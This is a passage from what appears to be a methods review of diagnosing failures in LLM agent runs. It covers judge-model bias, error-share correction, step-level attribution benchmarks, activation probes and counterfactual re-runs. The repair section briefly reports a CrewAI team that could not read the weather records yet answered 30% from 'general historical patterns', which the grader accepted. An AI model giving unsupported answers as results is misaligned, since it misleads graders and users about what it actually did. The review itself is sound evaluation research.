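Different judge models can assign different causes to the same failure. *MAESTRO* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave three language models the same final responses from teams of agents, along with the same correct answers and definitions of failure. The judges often agreed on whether a response was right but disagreed on the type of failure. When one team replied that its tools could not look up a politician's country, GPT-OSS-120B labeled this an empty prediction and Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled it a wrong fact. Neither label fits well, so the categories probably caused part of the disagreement.

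All three judges also did poorly on failures such as timeouts, which don't show up in a final response. One team could produce the correct answer, send it through a review loop and never submit it. A judge that is given a history containing the correct answer may label that run a success, so the judge's prompt should include the error or limit that ended the run.

Comparing labels from two judges built by different developers is a useful way to find uncertain runs, because people can then label the runs on which the judges disagree. Agreement is weaker evidence that a label is correct, since both judges can make the same mistake.

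Dubois and colleagues warn that judges sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models. In the Berkeley data, OpenAI models produced 919 (56%) of the 1,642 logs that an OpenAI model helped to label. It is unknown whether this affected the labels. An analyst can check for such bias by comparing the judge's precision and recall on its own developer's models and on other models. Hiding the model's name helps, but its writing style may still reveal it.

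Knowing a run's outcome can bias a judge, just as it can bias a human reader. Mixing in successful runs without revealing which they are tests for this bias in both. Any blocking failure the judge reports in a successful run is a false positive.

### Correcting a reported share

A scanner's mistakes distort the totals as well as individual labels. The share of runs that it flags is made up of real cases it catches and false alarms:

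flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With 30% of runs flagged, a sensitivity of 0.77 and a specificity of 0.95, the estimate is 0.25/0.72, or about 35%. In the worked example, this only reproduces what the reader had already found. The formula is more useful for a later batch that nobody has read, provided the scanner's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the new runs.

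Errors in the measured sensitivity and specificity carry over into the estimated share. If the sensitivity of 0.77 came from catching 46 of 60 real cases, its 95% interval is about 0.65 to 0.86. As sensitivity rises across that interval, the estimated share falls from 42% to 31%. This range does not include uncertainty in the specificity.

When a cause is rare, most flags are false alarms. If 20 of 1,000 runs have the cause, the same scanner catches about 15 of them and wrongly flags 49 others. It would flag 6.4% of runs when the true share is 2%, and about three in four of its flags would be wrong. If it flagged only 4% of a batch, the formula would give a negative share, which means the cause is too rare for this scanner to measure. People should read every flagged run in such cases.

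If a scanner flags nothing, its flag rate can't be corrected to estimate the true share. In one batch of 100 conversations, the pass-or-fail check that Zhang, Wang and Lei studied flagged none, while human review confirmed 23 defects. They also show that when sensitivity is low, the corrected estimate depends heavily on specificity. With 10% flagged and a sensitivity of 0.20, the true share would be 50% if the specificity were perfect and 33% if it were 0.95. They had not measured the specificity, so they offer these figures only as an illustration.

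Comparisons between models can mislead if the scanner reads one model's logs better than another's. Suppose that context loss causes 35% of failures for each of two models. The scanner catches 77% of these cases for the first model but only 55% for the second, which writes longer logs, and it wrongly flags 5% of other failures for both. It would then flag about 30% of the first model's failures and 22.5% of the second's, so the second model would appear to have less trouble with context loss. To rule this out, the analyst has to measure the scanner's errors separately for each model.

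## Finding the step at which the run went wrong

A developer who knows that a run failed because the agent lost context has an idea of what to fix, but not which step of the log to read first. In a run of 50 to 200 steps, a mistake at step 7 may only become visible at step 50, and *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* still lists finding the original mistake as an open problem. Most research on this problem uses logs from teams of agents, where a developer also wants to know which agent was responsible.

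### The decisive error

Zhang and colleagues gave the field its usual definition. A run τ is a sequence of actions, with exactly one agent acting at each step, and Z(τ) is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Suppose that agent *i* makes a mistake at step *t* of a failed run. Leave the earlier steps alone, replace the mistaken action with a correct one, and adjust the later actions "accordingly to ensure correctness". If τ′(*i*, *t*) is the altered run, the mistake is a decisive error when

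Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′(*i*, *t*)) = 0

In words, fixing that mistake turns the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts.

The difficult part is adjusting the later actions, because whether correcting a mistake rescues the archive run depends on what the agent does next.

| Mistake corrected | If the agent then carries on as it otherwise would | If every later action is also correct |
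|---|---|---|
| Step 3, malformed command | Fails, because the scaffold still deletes the rule | Succeeds |
| Step 8, prints large parts of the table | Probably succeeds, because the context window might not fill up | Succeeds |
| Step 14, averages all 400 records | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Step 18, misspelled file name | Fails, because the script would recompute 51.0 | Succeeds |

The right-hand column applies the definition as written. If every later action is correct, fixing any mistake makes the run succeed, provided the task is still solvable at that point. The decisive error is then always the first mistake. Here that is step 3, which the agent had already repaired.

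The clause about later actions does solve a problem, though, when a run contains more than one mistake. Suppose the agent had lost the rule and had also averaged the wrong column. Fixing either mistake alone would leave a wrong answer, so without the clause the run would have no decisive error. Correcting the later actions guarantees that there is one, but it sometimes means blaming a harmless step.

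Zhang and colleagues' annotators used their judgement to pick the most severe mistake that led directly to the failure, rather than applying the formula mechanically. They still sometimes labelled repaired errors, as in the run with the invented file path described earlier.

Barke and colleagues look instead for the blocking failure, the first error from which the agents do not recover. Chen and colleagues look for the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable, meaning no feasible continuation succeeds. If one agent invents a fact and a checker meant to catch inventions lets it through two steps later, Chen and colleagues blame the checker. This definition can err in the opposite direction, by picking a step that is too late. In the archive run, the agent could have noticed the status column and recomputed the average at any time before it submitted, so failure was strictly inevitable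 only at step 20. An annotator therefore has to decide which recoveries were realistic.

*DeFA* comes closest to the middle column of the table. Its method is to judge whether the run would have succeeded if it had continued from the corrected state. This avoids blaming the failure on errors that were repaired, but someone has to predict what the agent would have done next.

Under every version of Zhang and colleagues' definition, only agents act, so the scaffold cannot be blamed for deleting the rule. The blame would fall on the model at step 14, or at step 8 if printing the table counts as a mistake. Chen and colleagues assign blame to functional components, which can include parts of a scaffold, and this seems better for single agents.

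### Three ways to read a log

Zhang and colleagues used Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs labelled by experts, to test whether language models can locate decisive errors. The tasks are questions from GAIA and AssistantBench. In 126 of the runs, a program called CaptainAgent assembled a separate team of agents for each question, and the logs have at most ten steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a team of five agents that people designed, and their logs have 5 to 130 steps.

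The researchers compared three methods:

1. **Whole log at once.** Give the model the question and the complete log, and ask for the agent and the step.
2. **Step by step.** Show the model the log one step at a time and ask whether the newest step contains a mistake. Stop at the first "yes" and blame that step.
3. **Binary search.** Ask whether the mistake is in the first or second half of the log. Keep that half and repeat until one step remains.

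Reading the whole log takes one call to the model, but the model must find one line in a long text. Reading step by step keeps each question small, but each step is judged before its consequences are visible. On the archive run, the model would probably stop at step 3. If it wrongly objected to 5% of sound steps, it would get through 13 of them without a false alarm only about half the time (0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51). Binary search needs only seven choices for a log of 128 steps, but it cannot undo a wrong one. If each choice were right 90% of the time, all seven would be right 48% of the time.

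The table shows how often GPT-4o, a 2024 model, named the right agent and the right step when it also had the correct answer to the question.

| Method | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Whole log at once | 54.3% | 12.5% | 55.2% | 5.3% |
| Step by step | 35.2% | 25.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% |
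| Binary search | 44.1% | 24.0% | 51.7% | 6.9% |

("Short logs" are those of the generated teams and "long logs" those of Magentic-One.)

Reading the whole log was best for identifying the agent at fault, and reading step by step was usually best for identifying the step where the run went wrong. The paper's summary gives 53.5% accuracy for agents and 14.2% for steps as the results of "the best method", but each figure is the average for a different method.

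The methods did worse when they weren't given the correct answer. On the short logs, all three were then less accurate than random guessing at naming the step where the run went wrong, at 13.5%, 15.3% and 16.6%. This matters for diagnosing agents in real use, where nobody has the correct answer. On the long logs, the methods differ by only one to three logs, which is too little to interpret.

Accuracy also fell as logs grew. Zhang and colleagues sorted the Magentic-One logs into five groups by length, and in the longest group, from 93 to 130 steps, all three methods named the right step close to 0% of the time. The methods were more useful for narrowing down where a person would need to look. Reading the whole log picked a step within five of the right one in 43% of the Magentic-One logs.

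A combined method used the whole log to choose the agent and then checked only that agent's steps one by one. It raised step accuracy on the long logs to 12.3% but used nearly nine times as many tokens as reading the log once. Two models built for longer reasoning also had low step accuracy on the long logs, at best 13.8% for OpenAI's o1 and 6.9% for DeepSeek R1.

Totals over many runs were more reliable than single verdicts. When the researchers counted how often each Magentic-One agent was blamed, all three methods matched the experts in finding that the web-browsing agent made decisive errors most often. Two of the three also had the same top two agents as the experts. Mistakes in single verdicts can partly cancel out in a total, so a developer could reasonably use such counts to decide which agent to improve. But the test was easy, because it compared only four agents and a method that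 blamed the web agent by default would have passed. It also didn't check whether the methods found the right step.

All of these results describe models from 2024 and early 2025.

### Newer models and missing evidence

Newer models do much better with simple prompts. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 on Who&When. The models named the right step in 43% to 52% of the short logs and 25% to 39% of the long ones. These percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 short and 28 long logs. With so few long logs, a single one changes a model's score by 3.6 points, so the ranking of the five models means little.

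Some of the remaining errors come from missing evidence, because the Who&When logs omit the agents' inputs. Chen and colleagues' benchmark, TraceElephant, includes these inputs for its 220 failed runs of CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and the coding agent SWE-agent. Their best method for reading a finished log uses an agent that can navigate the log and look up details. It identified the right component in 65.9% of runs and the right step in 30.3%.

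When Chen and colleagues then removed the agents' inputs from the log, step accuracy fell from 30% to 19%. When they also removed the description of the system, it fell to 17%. With both removed, accuracy for the responsible component fell only from 66% to 54%. In the archive run, too, only the inputs show that the rule was gone.

The ranking of the three basic methods also changed. On TraceElephant, reading the whole log found the right step more often than reading step by step (28.1% against 16.7%). Chen and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reading did worse because their longer logs overfill the context window when the model reads them in growing pieces. An analyst should therefore test the methods on their own logs before choosing one.

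### When the symptoms look worse than the cause

Anyone reading a log has to separate a mistake from its consequences, which are often easier to see. An agent that clicks the wrong link may produce ten steps of error messages and retries that all look worse than the click. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, call this "downstream contamination". By their count, the Magentic-One logs in Who&When average 52 steps and the decisive error comes on average around step 15, so most of a typical log comes after that error. Chen and colleagues found the same difficulty in their own Magentic-One runs. Their method located 52% of the decisive errors that occurred in the last third of a run, 19% of those in the middle third and 8% of those in the first third.

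Barke and colleagues' system, AgentRx, checks each step of a run against rules instead of asking a model for an overall impression. A language model writes general rules from the tool descriptions and any written policy, then adds rules for each step based on the task and the run so far. Each rule has a condition for when it applies and a test that a program or a language model runs. In one run, an agent looked up a product and reported 11 available T-shirt options, so AgentRx wrote a rule to recount the options in the tool's output and compare the totals. A language-model judge then receives the broken rules with their evidence and picks the first one that is enough to explain the failure. It can disregard the rest.

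| Runs | Median steps | Judge alone | Judge with AgentRx evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service (τ-bench) | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Cloud-service faults | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Magentic-One | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Runs from earlier datasets | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

The table uses GPT-5 as the judge, and its last column gives the best of several variants. The evidence helped considerably in customer service, where the system can check the log against a written policy. On the Magentic-One runs, the gain was less than two logs out of 44, and it disappeared with o3 as the judge. The 75% improvement that the paper highlights is over the older Who&When method, not over a plain GPT-5 judge.

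A broken rule can also be a symptom rather than the root cause. In one Magentic-One run, the lead agent wrongly assumed that a file had downloaded and based its plan on that, but AgentRx drew the judge's attention to a safety block at step 51 instead.

*DeFA* traces how information moved through a run to tell the original error from its symptoms. It first draws a graph linking each step to the earlier steps it used, such as a calculation to the table its numbers came from. It then marks steps that may have broken a requirement of the task and draws a second graph of how each suspected error spread or was corrected. Finally, a language model compares the suspected steps. In one Who&When run, a web agent retrieved a film ranking at step 12. An assistant used it at step 16 to count the films that appeared in two rankings, and the answer given at step 19 was five. The correct count was six, because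 the retrieved table was complete but the assistant had missed *Demon Slayer*. *DeFA* picked step 16 as the error, as the experts had.

With three different models from 2026, *DeFA* found the right step in 49% to 53% of the Who&When logs, 8 to 10 percentage points better than the best competing method. The gain came from the links between errors. When the researchers gave the final judge the same candidate steps without the links, accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. The method is still weak on long logs, finding the right step in 17.2% of those with 33 to 130 steps.

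*DeFA* also reports scores of 76% to 80% on 300 text logs from Who&When Pro, a newer dataset whose makers planted the errors. These logs are easier, since a model asked about the whole log already scored 68% to 72%. The labels are also much less doubtful, because the position of a planted error is known.

In the same experiments, when a model read each of the original Who&When logs whole, it named the exact step only 15% to 18% of the time but came within one step 46% to 47% of the time. In the near misses, the model may have miscounted, or it may have blamed a bad request where the experts blamed the reply to it. Asking the model to quote the step it blamed would show which happened.

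### Signals inside the model

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues do not ask the model for a verdict. They have an open-weight model read failed runs and record its activations, the numbers it computes internally, for each step. Most steps in a failed run are ordinary, so the main patterns in these numbers describe ordinary behaviour. A step gets a high error score if it fits a selected set of those patterns poorly. The method then passes suspicion backwards:

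final score of a step = its own score + γ × (average score of the later steps, weighted by how much each drew on it)

The weights come from the model's attention, which measures how strongly the model uses one part of a text when processing another. The constant γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the later steps count. In the archive run, the score of step 14 would rise if the steps after it looked suspicious and drew mainly on the average computed at step 14.

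With two small models, of 8 and 9 billion parameters, the method found the right step in 46% to 48% of the short Who&When logs and 29% to 34% of the long ones. Passing suspicion backwards raised the 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the short logs from 39% to 48%. On another dataset, it added less than half a percentage point.

The method needs no step-level labels for training, as the researchers say, but they used labelled runs to choose its settings. On the short logs, the selected set of patterns scored 39% before any passing back, while using all the patterns scored 12%. An analyst with no labelled runs could not be sure of choosing good settings.

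Zheng and colleagues tested whether a model that names the wrong step still contains information about the right one. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, on logs with known decisive steps. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the probe found the right step in 48% of the short logs, compared with 14% for the best prompt. The researchers then strengthened the link between the parts of the model whose attention tends to fall on the failing step and the parts that produce its answer. With this change, the model's own answers were right 30% of the time.

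The comparison is somewhat unfair to prompting because the probe learned from the experts' labels and the prompted model did not. The probe could have picked up those annotators' habits as well as signs of real mistakes. On the long logs, no small model in Zheng and colleagues' comparison scored above 11%, and no commercial model scored below 25%. These figures don't fit their conclusion that larger models barely help, which they base on the commercial models only "modestly" beating the small ones.

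The table puts the Who&When results side by side.

| Method | Model reading the log | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | None | 19% short, 4% long |
| Zhang and colleagues, step by step | GPT-4o | 15–26% short, 7–9% long |
| Zheng and colleagues, direct prompting | Five commercial models from 2026 | 43–52% short, 25–39% long |
| Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues | Two small open-weight models | 46–48% short, 29–34% long |
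| AgentRx, as tested for *DeFA* | Three models from 2026 | 36–40% of all logs |
| *DeFA* | The same three models | 49–53% of all logs |

Direct prompting of the commercial models scores between 38% and 47% on the short and long logs combined, not far below *DeFA*. The comparison is loose because the models and test logs differ, but it suggests that an analyst should first try a strong model with a plain prompt and use its result as the baseline for anything more complicated.

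### Whether one step can take the blame

Every accuracy figure above assumes that only one step can correctly be blamed for each failed run. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., March 2026) argues that several steps can often be blamed with good reason, because people differ about what the agents should have done. Given the same log, one analyst may think the agents should have searched the web first and blame the step where they wrote code instead. Another may accept the choice to write code and blame a later bug.

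MP-Bench has 289 logs from the same two kinds of agent team as Who&When. Three experts, with 5 to more than 10 years of experience, read every log independently. For each step, they recorded whether it contributed to the failure, and if so, why and what the agent should have done. They spent about 346 hours in total and did not have to reach a consensus afterwards.

Of the steps that at least one expert flagged, all three flagged only 16.2%. Two flagged 27.8%, and just one flagged 56.1%.

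The benchmark keeps these differences by ranking the steps of each log by how many experts flagged them. A language model reads the log three times and ranks the steps by how often it flagged them. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the model ranks the steps flagged by the most experts first. On the long logs, a random ranking scored 0.13 and the six models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. On the short logs, a random ranking scored 0.31 and the models scored between 0.39 and 0.79. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest on both.

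Using three different models once each worked better than using one model three times. It raised the best score from 0.44 to 0.50 on the long logs and from 0.79 to 0.82 on the short ones. Different models disagreed with one another more than repeated readings by the same model did, so each added something new.

From these results, In and colleagues conclude that language models can locate failures, and that earlier benchmarks made them look bad by accepting only one answer. The first conclusion seems right, but the second does not follow from their experiment because they changed the models as well as the scoring. They did not test GPT-4o on the new benchmark or the newer models on the old one. Zheng and colleagues did test newer models on Who&When, and those did far better than GPT-4o even though the benchmark still accepted only one answer. The poor original results were therefore largely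 due to the models of the time.

The disagreement between the experts is also hard to interpret because In and colleagues asked for every step that contributed to the failure, not for the decisive one. Two experts could agree on the decisive step and still list different smaller errors. Some differences may be oversights. If every flagged step were a real error and each expert independently noticed 40% of the real errors, only one expert would have flagged 55% of the flagged steps. This simple model predicts that all three experts would flag 8% of these steps, but they actually flagged 16%, so it doesn't fully explain the disagreement. Even so, the 56% can't be read as the rate at which experts hold different views.

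People agree considerably more when they have to choose one step under a shared rule. As noted earlier, Luan and colleagues found agreement on 74% of runs, and Chen and colleagues reported an alpha of 0.64. Barke and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.89 between pairs of annotators on 30 runs, though they do not separate agreement on the step from agreement on the category. These figures are good evidence that careful readers will pick the same step in most failed runs, though they differ on a sizeable minority.

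Naming a single step also gives a developer a place to start and makes totals across runs easier to compare, because each run counts once. A reader allowed to list many steps can look accurate by listing nearly all of them, which is why In and colleagues need a ranking.

The archive run is the strongest evidence for allowing several answers. A correction at any one of steps 8, 11 and 14 could rescue it, with a different repair at each step. A rule that picks only the earliest or the most severe step leaves out the other two. *DeFA* notes that Who&When Pro now accepts more than one answer for some of its runs, which is a sensible compromise.

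For a batch of runs, an analyst can record one main step per run under a fixed rule, such as choosing the blocking failure, and list any other step whose correction would plausibly have made the run succeed. The analyst counts the main step in the totals and gives the list to whoever has to repair the agent, since one of the other steps may well be the easiest to fix.

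## Testing a suspected cause by changing it and running again

The archive run probably failed because the agent lost the exclusion rule, but the log can't show what the agent would have done if it still had the rule. To test this, an analyst has to put the rule back and run the agent again several times. Reruns cost money, so it helps to check the existing runs first. A fault that is just as common in successful runs is unlikely to be the cause.

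### Comparing failed and successful runs

Kirgis and colleagues recommend first counting how often a fault appears among failures and among successes. To measure how strongly the fault goes with failure, they suggest a risk ratio:

risk ratio = success rate of runs with the fault / success rate of runs without it

In the earlier example of 100 runs, 12% of the runs with a loop succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. The risk ratio is about 0.22, so a run with a loop was roughly a fifth as likely to succeed. A ratio of 1 would mean that runs with and without a loop succeeded equally often.

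*Think Locally, Explain Globally* found incorrect verification in 66% of Gemini-3-Flash's failed runs and 14% of its successful ones. The gap was 40 percentage points for Kimi-K2 and 44 for GPT-OSS-120B. Step repetition differed much less between the two groups, appearing in 71% of Gemini-3-Flash's failed runs and 59% of its successful ones.

These percentages alone don't give a risk ratio, which also depends on the share of runs that failed. If half of Gemini-3-Flash's runs had failed, runs with incorrect verification would have succeeded about 18% of the time and the others 72%, a ratio of 0.24. If only a quarter had failed, the success rates would be 39% and 88%, a ratio of 0.44. The same fault can therefore look less harmful in a model that succeeds more often.

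Even a large gap doesn't establish a cause, because hard tasks may produce both the fault and the failure. Comparing runs of the same task can reduce this problem. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that analysts with enough runs use a regression that accounts for differences between tasks and models, but they advise against causal claims without an experiment.

Part of the gap can also come from how a fault is defined. An agent that checks a wrong answer and approves it has verified incorrectly, almost by definition, and an agent with a right answer has fewer chances to make that mistake.

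The comparison can also hide a real cause. Malformed commands may be equally common in failed and successful runs because agents usually recover from them, yet one could still make a particular run fail by using up the last of its budget.

### Changing one thing and continuing

A stronger test is to return to the moment before the suspected error and change only the suspected cause:

1. Write down the suspected cause and the result that would count against it.
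2. Restore the conversation, the files and everything else the agent could affect to their state just before the error.
3. Change one thing. In the archive run, this means adding the rule about withdrawn records to the one-line goal that the scaffold left at step 11.
4. Let the agent continue without further help, and grade the result with the original grader.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times.
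6. Continue from the same point just as many times *without* the change.

Researchers often skip the last step, the control. Agents vary from run to run, so a failed run might have succeeded on a second try without any correction. Luan and colleagues repeated 54 successful runs three times each under the same settings, with zero temperature (the setting that controls the randomness of the model's word choice). Even so, 85 of the 162 repeats failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once.

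Suppose an analyst continues the archive run from step 11 ten times with the rule restored and ten times without it. Eight of the corrected runs succeed, and so do three of the unchanged ones. Without the unchanged runs for comparison, the analyst would probably have credited the correction with all eight successes, although about three would have happened anyway.

Fisher's exact test gives the probability that luck alone would produce a split at least as uneven as eight successes to three if 11 successes and nine failures were divided at random between two groups of ten runs. That probability is about 7% (p ≈ 0.07), so ten runs per group don't settle the question, even though the success rates differ by 50 percentage points. With 20 runs per group and the same success rates (16 successes against six), p would be about 0.004. The analyst should fix the number of runs in advance, because adding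 runs until the result looks convincing makes it easier to mistake luck for a real effect.

Other results would call for different explanations:

| Unchanged | Corrected | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | The suspected cause was blocking the run |
| 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | The original run was unlucky after this point |
| 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | The suspicion is wrong, the agent did not act on the correction, or something else also blocks the run |

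### Automating the test

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) automated this kind of test for teams of agents in *DoVer*. They had reviewed 29 logs from the Who&When dataset and, in 14 of them, doubted that the expert had picked the step that caused the failure. They therefore judged a diagnosis by whether acting on it repaired the run.

The system first splits a failed log into sections, starting a new one wherever the team made a new plan. For each section, a language model names a suspected agent and step, gives a reason, and writes a correction to either the plan or the lead agent's instructions to another agent. The system then tests each correction three times by restoring the saved state, inserting the correction and letting the team continue.

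Both the teams and the corrections used GPT-4o. Magentic-One worked on web research questions from AssistantBench and GAIA, and a different team worked on school-level maths problems.

| Tasks | Corrections tested | Re-runs that succeeded | Diagnosis confirmed | Partly confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% | 15% | 4% | 14% | 67% |
| GAIA, all levels | 99 | 17.6% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 58% |
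| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 35% | 13% | 24% | 29% |
| Maths problems | 198 | 49.0% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

A diagnosis counted as confirmed if at least two of the three re-runs succeeded, and as refuted if at least two carried out the correction but made little or no progress.

The success rates are the share of re-runs that succeeded, not the share of failures that the method repaired. The web research failures that the system tried to correct received about three corrections each on average. On the maths problems, the system produced a correction for only 141 of the 214 failures, so the 49% success rate excludes the other 73.

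The main results also lack the control, in which the run continues unchanged. If an unchanged continuation would succeed 30% of the time, a correction with no effect would still produce at least two successes in three about 22% of the time, and the system would count the diagnosis as confirmed. Nobody knows the real rate for these runs, so some of the confirmed diagnoses may be luck. Ma and colleagues did try two methods that criticise the finished answer and then revise it or let the team continue for another round. Neither rescued any of 26 GAIA failures, which is some evidence that extra effort alone was not enough, but both methods started at the end of the run, after it had already gone wrong.

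The refuted and inconclusive cases are also useful. In one run, the diagnosis was that the web agent had failed to find a data file, but the agent had already opened the file, and telling it to open the file again didn't help. In another, the correction told the web agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but it had no tool for that and scrolled down a single page, so the rerun didn't show whether the diagnosis was right. When the researchers later added the missing tool and improved PDF handling, the system solved three cases that had been inconclusive.

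Ma and colleagues also found that several corrections could each repair the same failure. This supports listing more than one step per run, as the archive run suggested.

### Repair or a fresh attempt

Luan and colleagues compared targeted repairs with starting again, using the 536 failed runs that their annotators had labelled. The three teams were AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One, all running on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

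The software records every reply that the team of agents receives from a model or a tool. To replay a run, it restarts the team and returns the recorded replies, as long as each new request matches the original. At a chosen step, it stops using the recording, and the models and tools respond live again.

The researchers first replayed each failure three times with no correction, running the agent live from the step that human annotators had marked. The same failure recurred in 80.78% of replays, compared with 67.97% of attempts that started from scratch. The gap was about 10 percentage points when the replay preserved only two or three steps, the usual case, and 26 points when it preserved nine or more. The history before the marked step was identical every time, so the remaining variation arose from that step onward. In one case, three identical histories led to three different unsupported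 answers. In another, Wikipedia's server had answered the original request but rejected the replayed one.

They then tested six ways to repair the failures. In the targeted repair, fixed rules flagged steps with visible symptoms, such as repeating an action without new information, and a language model confirmed or rejected each flag. The software replayed the run up to the flagged step and added an instruction to reconsider, along with the symptom and the evidence for it.

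| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Replay to the last step, general instruction to re-check | 1 | 1.31% |
| Replay to a random step, general instruction to re-check | 1 | 3.73% |
| Start again with general criticism of the failed answer | 3 | 3.73% |
| Start again after reflecting on the failed answer | 3 | 4.29% |
| Start again without guidance | 3 | 6.90% |
| Replay to a suspicious step, instruction naming the symptom | 1 | 20.15% |

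A single targeted repair succeeded almost three times as often as up to three fresh attempts. It did better with all three teams, with success rates of 25.00% against 3.80% for CrewAI and 16.37% against 8.19% for AG2, where the gap was smallest. The two methods mostly succeeded on different runs. The targeted repair alone succeeded on 94 failures, fresh attempts alone on 23, and both on 14. Neither succeeded on the other 405.

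Starting again has an advantage when the early steps were bad, because a replay keeps them. A targeted repair should do better when the early steps were sound and the symptom is specific enough to act on. Replaying from a random step did worse than starting again, though it had one attempt instead of three, so keeping the early steps was of little use by itself.

Luan and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not show whether the choice of step or the wording of the instruction made the difference. It also lacks the most direct control, which is to continue from the suspicious step with no instruction and count the successes. The unchanged replays can't replace that control because they often started from a different step, and the researchers counted only whether the same failure recurred. It recurred in about 81% of those replays, so up to 19% could have succeeded, but the 3.73%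 for a random step suggests that the true figure is much lower.

A re-run can also succeed even if the original fault remains. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023, and the CrewAI team could not get the weather records from the web pages. On a fresh attempt, the team still couldn't read the records, but it answered 30%, which the grader accepted. The team said it had based the figure on general historical patterns. Analysts therefore have to read the logs of successful re-runs too, to confirm that the suspected fault is gone.

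### Changing the design

Developers usually want a repair that will help with future tasks, so they need to change the system and rerun the whole test set. The Berkeley study, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, did this with ChatDev, the simulated software company. The chief product officer agent sometimes ended a discussion without the chief executive agent's agreement. The researchers changed the workflow to give the chief executive the final say, and the success rate rose by 9.4 percentage points with the same model (GPT-4o) and task prompt. Elsewhere, the paper attributes this gain to better descriptions of the agents' roles, so it is not quite clear how much changed at once. In a separate experiment, adding a check of the program against the task's overall goal raised the success rate by 15.6 points.

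The test set had 30 programming problems, so if the team attempted each problem once, the gains amount to about three and five more solved problems. If the true success rate were 30% before and after a change, two rounds of 30 attempts would still differ by three or more successes about half the time, and by five or more about one time in five. The results fit the claim that the workflow was causing failures, but they are weak evidence unless the researchers repeated the runs. Many failures remained after both changes.

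Re-running the whole test set, rather than only the failures, also shows whether a repair breaks tasks that used to work. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* that a sensible change to one part of a workflow can disrupt other parts that depend on it. Their system checks each proposed repair against the requirements of the connected parts before running it. It repaired 71.3% of failures in workflows from three commercial platforms, 11.9% to 27.6% better than the other methods they tried.

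### Where re-running fails

Some states cannot be restored. A recorded reply reproduces what the agent saw, but not the effect of what it did. If an agent placed an order at step 5, the replay will show that the order went through, although the shop's database contains no such order. Later steps may then fail for a reason unrelated to the suspected cause. Luan and colleagues used 200 tasks, 70 of which involved changing data, and did not exclude runs that might have had this problem. An evaluator who controls the whole test environment can save a copy of it at each step, but this is not possible with a live website. The published Who&When logs did not contain enough information to restore any state, so *DoVer* had to use newly collected failures.

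A correction can also leak the answer, so it should generally contain only information that the agent had already received or could have found by that point. Restoring the exclusion rule in the archive run is fair because the task gave the agent that rule. Telling the agent that the average should be close to 50 would be unfair, because a success would then show only that it can follow a hint. Luan and colleagues left the correct answer and the grade out of their repair instructions for this reason.

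A correction can leak the answer even if it only reorders information. In one experiment in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, the researchers reordered the agents' investigations so that the paths from the symptoms to the root cause came first, without adding new information. The share of problems that agents solved in most of their attempts rose by 14% to 70%, depending on the model. The experiment is good evidence that the order matters, but it probably overstates what a realistic correction would achieve, because only someone who already knew the root cause could have chosen that order.

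Even a fair correction may help only because it makes the agent stop and think. The analyst can check this by adding a third group of runs that receives a general reminder of similar length at the same step, such as "check your work against the task".

The test is harder still when a failure has several causes. In the version of the archive run where the agent also averages the wrong column, neither correction alone would fix any of the ten runs, so an analyst who tested them separately would reject both true causes. The analyst needs four groups of runs: no correction, each correction alone, and both together. Three suspected causes would need eight groups. In other cases, any one of several corrections would fix the run. A successful correction therefore shows that the change was enough to prevent the failure, but there may be other causes.

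Then there is the cost. At 20 continuations per suspected cause, testing one cause for each of 1,000 failed runs would take 20,000 continuations. A late error is fairly cheap to test, because only the steps after it have to run again, but an early one costs nearly as much as a whole run. (Luan and colleagues report that targeted repair needed fewer model calls per success than starting again. Their counts look incomplete, though. With AG2, 157 failures remained unrepaired after three fresh attempts each, which makes at least 471 attempts, yet the published total is 400 calls.)

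An analyst can use less compute by testing a whole category of failures. The analyst draws 30 runs at random from those labelled "context loss" and continues each one twice, once with the lost information restored and once unchanged. Suppose that only the corrected continuation succeeds for 12 runs, only the unchanged one succeeds for two, and both have the same outcome for the other 16. McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs with different outcomes, gives a p-value of about 0.01. The analyst learns from these 60 continuations that restoring lost information generally helps with this kind of failure, but one pair of continuations cannot establish why any single run failed.

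## What the causes of failure say about ability

A table of causes can support very different claims about the same model. Every genuine attempt that failed is evidence that the agent will usually fail the task when set up exactly as tested. This includes runs spoiled by a clumsy scaffold, because the scaffold is part of the setup. Only failures that nobody could easily have prevented are evidence that the model cannot do the task however it is set up. One success without cheating is enough to show that the model *can* do the task, though it doesn't show how often the model would succeed.

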